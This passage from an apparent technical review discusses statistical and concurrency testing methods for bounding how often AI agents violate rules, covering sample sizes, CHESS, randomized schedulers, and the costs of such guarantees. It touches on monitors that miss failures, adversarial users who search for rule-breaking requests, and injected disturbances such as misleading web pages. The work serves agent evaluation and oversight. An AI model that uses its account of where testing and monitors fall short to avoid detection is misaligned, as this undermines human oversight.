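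If the true rate is 1%, the sequential test takes roughly 290 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 500. But nobody can say beforehand how long the sequential test will take. Jegourel, Sun and Dong, in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, study sequential methods for estimating a probability to reduce the number of compute-intensive simulations.

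A tester who has only old logs cannot request another run. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* presents a method for drawing conclusions from the available runs, but the tester cannot fully control the probability of error.

### Rare violations

An error of 0.01 is too large if the agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs, because an estimate of zero would count as accurate. It is more useful to calculate how many runs it takes to see at least one violation. If each run has probability p of a violation, the probability of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. For one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 runs.

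The same calculation gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If N runs contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/N. If they contain one, the bound is about 4.7/N. Estimating a small probability p takes far more runs than detecting a violation. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of p, we need about 384/p runs, or 3.8 million if p is one in 10,000.

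Importance sampling can reduce these numbers by making violations more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. If a violation depends on a server error that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the tester can simulate the error in one run out of ten. Each violation in a run with the error then counts as 0.001 violations, the ratio of the error's true probability to its simulated one. The same correction could work for a language model's tokens, whose probabilities the tester can compute if the weights are available. But the correction for a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and a run of 40 steps with 214 tokens each has 8,560 of them. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 5% in either direction, one run will often count a hundred times as much as another, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. The method is therefore easier to use for a few events in the environment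 than for everything the model writes.

### Runs with few interruptions

Some failures are rare because they need unusual timing, even though the timing matters at only a few moments in the run. Researchers who test concurrent programs have used this fact to find such failures with far fewer runs.

In *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, Qadeer and Rehof limit how often a run may switch between threads. They study Boolean programs, the kind SLAM produces. No algorithm can decide, for every Boolean program with several threads and unlimited recursion, whether it can fail. They prove that the problem becomes decidable if the number of switches has a fixed bound. A thread may still take any number of steps between switches. The check covers every run within the bound but can miss errors that need more switches. In a transaction system of about 10,000 lines, one real error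 needed four switches.

Musuvathi and Qadeer, in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, count only preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. Switches after a thread finishes or gets blocked are free, so the search can always follow a program to its end. If n threads take at most k steps each, of which at most b can block, the number of runs with c preemptions is at most

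C(nk, c) · (nb + c)!

The first factor is the number of ways to choose where the c preemptions occur among the nk steps, and the second is the number of orders in which the resulting pieces can run. Two threads of 100 steps each, which block only when they finish, can interleave in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways. At most 1,200 of these have one preemption, and at most 477,600 have two.

The search tries all runs without preemptions, then all runs with one, and so on. It found nine previously unknown errors, each needing at most two preemptions. Covering all states can require many more. In one program, a queue shared by two threads, reaching 90% of the states took eight preemptions, and reaching all of them took 11.

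Microsoft testers used this strategy in a tool called CHESS. In *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues report that CHESS found 27 errors in eight systems, 25 of them previously unknown. Months of stress testing, in which testers run a program repeatedly under heavy load, had missed 21 of them. In another case, a nightly test had failed once after many months of passing. CHESS reproduced the failure, a deadlock, in just over 20 seconds, after 6,737 interleavings.

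### Random priorities

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, describes probabilistic concurrency testing, which chooses the order of threads at random instead of enumerating the orders. The method depends on the depth of an error, the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantees the error will occur. If a program crashes whenever thread 2 reads a variable before thread 1 sets it, the depth is 1. If thread 1 must change the variable after thread 2 has tested it but before thread 2 uses it, the depth is 2.

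For a program with n threads, k steps in total and an error of depth d, the scheduler works as follows:

1. Give each thread a different random priority, with all of them above d − 1.
2. Choose d − 1 random steps of the run as change points, numbered from 1 to d − 1.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority among those that can move. When a thread reaches change point i, lower its priority to i.

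A single run finds an error of depth d with probability at least 1/(n·kᵈ⁻¹). For depth 1, the run finds the error if the thread whose step must come late gets the lowest of the n priorities, which has probability 1/n. For depth 2, a change point must also fall on the right step out of k, which multiplies the probability by 1/k.

If an error occurs only when one thread takes 100 steps before the other takes its first, random priorities produce that order with probability 1/2, while flipping a coin before every step produces it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰.

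Pbzip2, a compression program, had an error of depth 2. The main thread frees a lock and then exits, and the program crashes if another thread releases the lock between these two steps. The test used four threads and 1,981 synchronization operations, the only steps at which the scheduler needs to switch threads. Each run is therefore guaranteed at least a 1/(4 × 1,981) chance of finding the error, or about one in 7,900. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 23,700 runs. In practice, the scheduler found it in 70% of runs, so three runs give a 97% chance. One reason is that the scheduler always delays the main thread's exit, which satisfies one of the two constraints.

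Burckhardt and colleagues ran each of the following programs a million times per method. "Random delays" means inserting pauses at random synchronization operations.

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | Random priorities | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
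| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

The result for Splash-Barnes is slightly below the guarantee because the implementation sometimes changes priorities to keep threads from waiting forever. The method also found previously unknown errors in Firefox and Internet Explorer, and two errors in the test programs that earlier work had missed. On the two programs where Burckhardt and colleagues could compare the method with CHESS, it found the errors in the 6th and 35th runs, while CHESS needed about 200 and 1,000 runs.

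The guarantee applies to one fixed test input, and the scheduler deliberately produces unusual orders, so the guaranteed probability does not estimate how often the program fails in use. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) extended guarantees of this kind to distributed systems, whose parts communicate over a network.

### Independent runs of an agent

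Statistical model checking needs only two of the six conditions that the classical techniques rely on: a limit on run length and a precise property. It also doesn't merge histories that behave differently, which can make a Markov chain fitted to recorded runs inaccurate.

The runs must be independent and come from a fixed distribution of tasks, users and environments. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states the same assumption for success rates over repeated attempts. Testers can easily violate it by accident. Suppose an agent always breaks a rule on 1% of tasks and never on the others. A tester who draws 100 tasks at random and runs each one 100 times has 10,000 runs, but there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no task on which the agent breaks the rule. Drawing 10,000 different tasks and running each one once would almost certainly reveal the problem. Memory that carries over from one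 run to the next also makes runs dependent.

The guarantee also depends on judging every run correctly. Younes and Simmons extend the sequential test to judgments with a known maximum error rate, but such errors are a serious problem when violations are rare. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation and an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, 30,000 runs will produce about 300 false alarms and about three real violations. People can review the flagged runs, but they can't easily find the violations the judge missed.

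*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation in which a language model controlled one of the agents. It estimated the average share of "happy" agents over 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. This took only 20 runs because the results varied little between runs. The analysis took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without a language model, because each run required 61 model calls of about 7.3 seconds each. Twenty runs would not be enough to check most safety rules, which requires estimating the probability of a rare violation rather than an average.

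Other work on agents bounds different errors. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential tests to decide when a verifier's scores justify flagging a trajectory as unsuccessful. It controls the false alarm rate, the probability of flagging a successful trajectory. This makes alarms more trustworthy but does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, since a monitor that never flags anything also has a false alarm rate of zero.

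### The cost of a guarantee

The next table gives a budget for an agent with 40 tool calls per run, the median in *Interlock*. It assumes one model call per tool call and 7.3 seconds per model call, as in the simulation above, so a run takes just under five minutes. All rows use 95% confidence.

| Goal | Runs | Model calls | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a probability to within 10 points | 185 | 7,400 | 15 hours |
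| Estimate it to within 1 point | 18,445 | 737,800 | 62 days |
| See a one-in-1,000 violation at least once | 2,995 | 119,800 | 10 days |
| See a one-in-10,000 violation at least once | 29,956 | 1.2 million | 101 days |
| See a one-in-a-million violation at least once | 3 million | 120 million | 28 years |

At an illustrative price of one dollar per run, the second column also gives the total price in dollars. Independent runs can happen in parallel, so a hundred copies of the agent would reduce 101 days to about one. Hérault and colleagues likewise found that doubling the number of computers halved the time. But parallel runs do not reduce the price, and every new version of the agent needs a new test.

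A developer can therefore afford to rule out violation rates of around one in 1,000, or one in 10,000 with a larger budget. Even the lower rate may be too high for a widely used agent. At one violation in 10,000 runs, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would break the rule about 100 times a day.

### Changed conditions and users who search

The guarantee covers only the distribution that the tester sampled from. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which studies when to intervene in an agent's run, replaces independence with a weaker assumption called exchangeability. The runs, including the future run that the guarantee covers, may depend on one another, but their order must not matter. This still rules out a systematic difference between past and future runs.

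Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, shows how badly a passed test can mislead when conditions change. In one experiment, a planning program uses a model to choose the moves of a cart on a line with a wall. The test compares the model with reality in runs with random moves. In the most extreme setting, only 0.24% of random runs touch the wall, so a test with 100 runs would accept a model without the wall 79% of the time. But the planner drives the cart into the wall and gets stuck in every episode, because the model predicts a large reward beyond it. Aguilar Martín also calculated the region where the test could reliably rule out an error as large as the missing wall, and only about 2% of the planner's queries fell there.

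A user who searches for failures changes the distribution in the same way. Suppose an agent's average failure rate is one in 10,000 because one request in 10,000 always makes it break the rule. A user who finds that request can cause a violation every time. The estimated average is correct, but it doesn't bound the failure rate this user can cause.

A user's choices have no probabilities, so the system is formally a Markov decision process. PRISM's manual warns that random runs are not well defined for such a process. The tool can still sample one by picking among the options with equal probability, but this is a poor model of an attacker. A tester can instead write a program that attacks the agent and sample the agent's runs against that program. The resulting bound is valid for that attacker but not for a better one.

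### Do agent failures have a small depth?

If agent failures usually depend on a few events, testers could search for them the way they search for concurrency errors, instead of waiting for the events to happen by chance.

Conflicts between agents are the clearest candidates. In Khan's example of stale generation, the second agent must change the travel date after the first agent reads it and before the first agent books. These are two ordering constraints, so the depth is 2. Traffic that reaches a database before another call has created it needs only one ordering constraint. With two agents that make 40 tool calls each, random priorities would produce a given conflict of depth 2 with probability at least 1/(2 × 80), or one in 160. About 480 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it. This assumes the models make the same calls whenever they get the same inputs. If the first agent acts on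 the old date only half the time, the number of runs doubles.

For a single agent, the corresponding events would be disturbances such as a failed tool call, a misleading web page or a compaction that drops a rule. With ten kinds of disturbance and a run of 40 steps, there are 400 ways to insert one and 78,000 ways to insert two at different steps. A tester could try all 400 single insertions and a random sample of the pairs. Because the model's replies vary, each case would need several runs.

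The evidence that this would find most failures is weak. Khan's conflicts and the rules lost in compaction show that some agent failures have simple causes, but researchers are more likely to notice and explain such failures than complicated ones. The evidence from concurrent programs has a similar bias, because CHESS tries runs with few preemptions first. Agent failures also arise differently. A thread's next step follows from its code and the values it reads, so a few ordering constraints can force an error. An agent's next step depends on its whole context, and a failure may result from many small influences over a long run, none of which would cause it alone. The failure's depth could then be close to the length of the run. For two agents, 40 steps and a depth of 5, the guaranteed probability of finding the failure is already down to one in 82 million.
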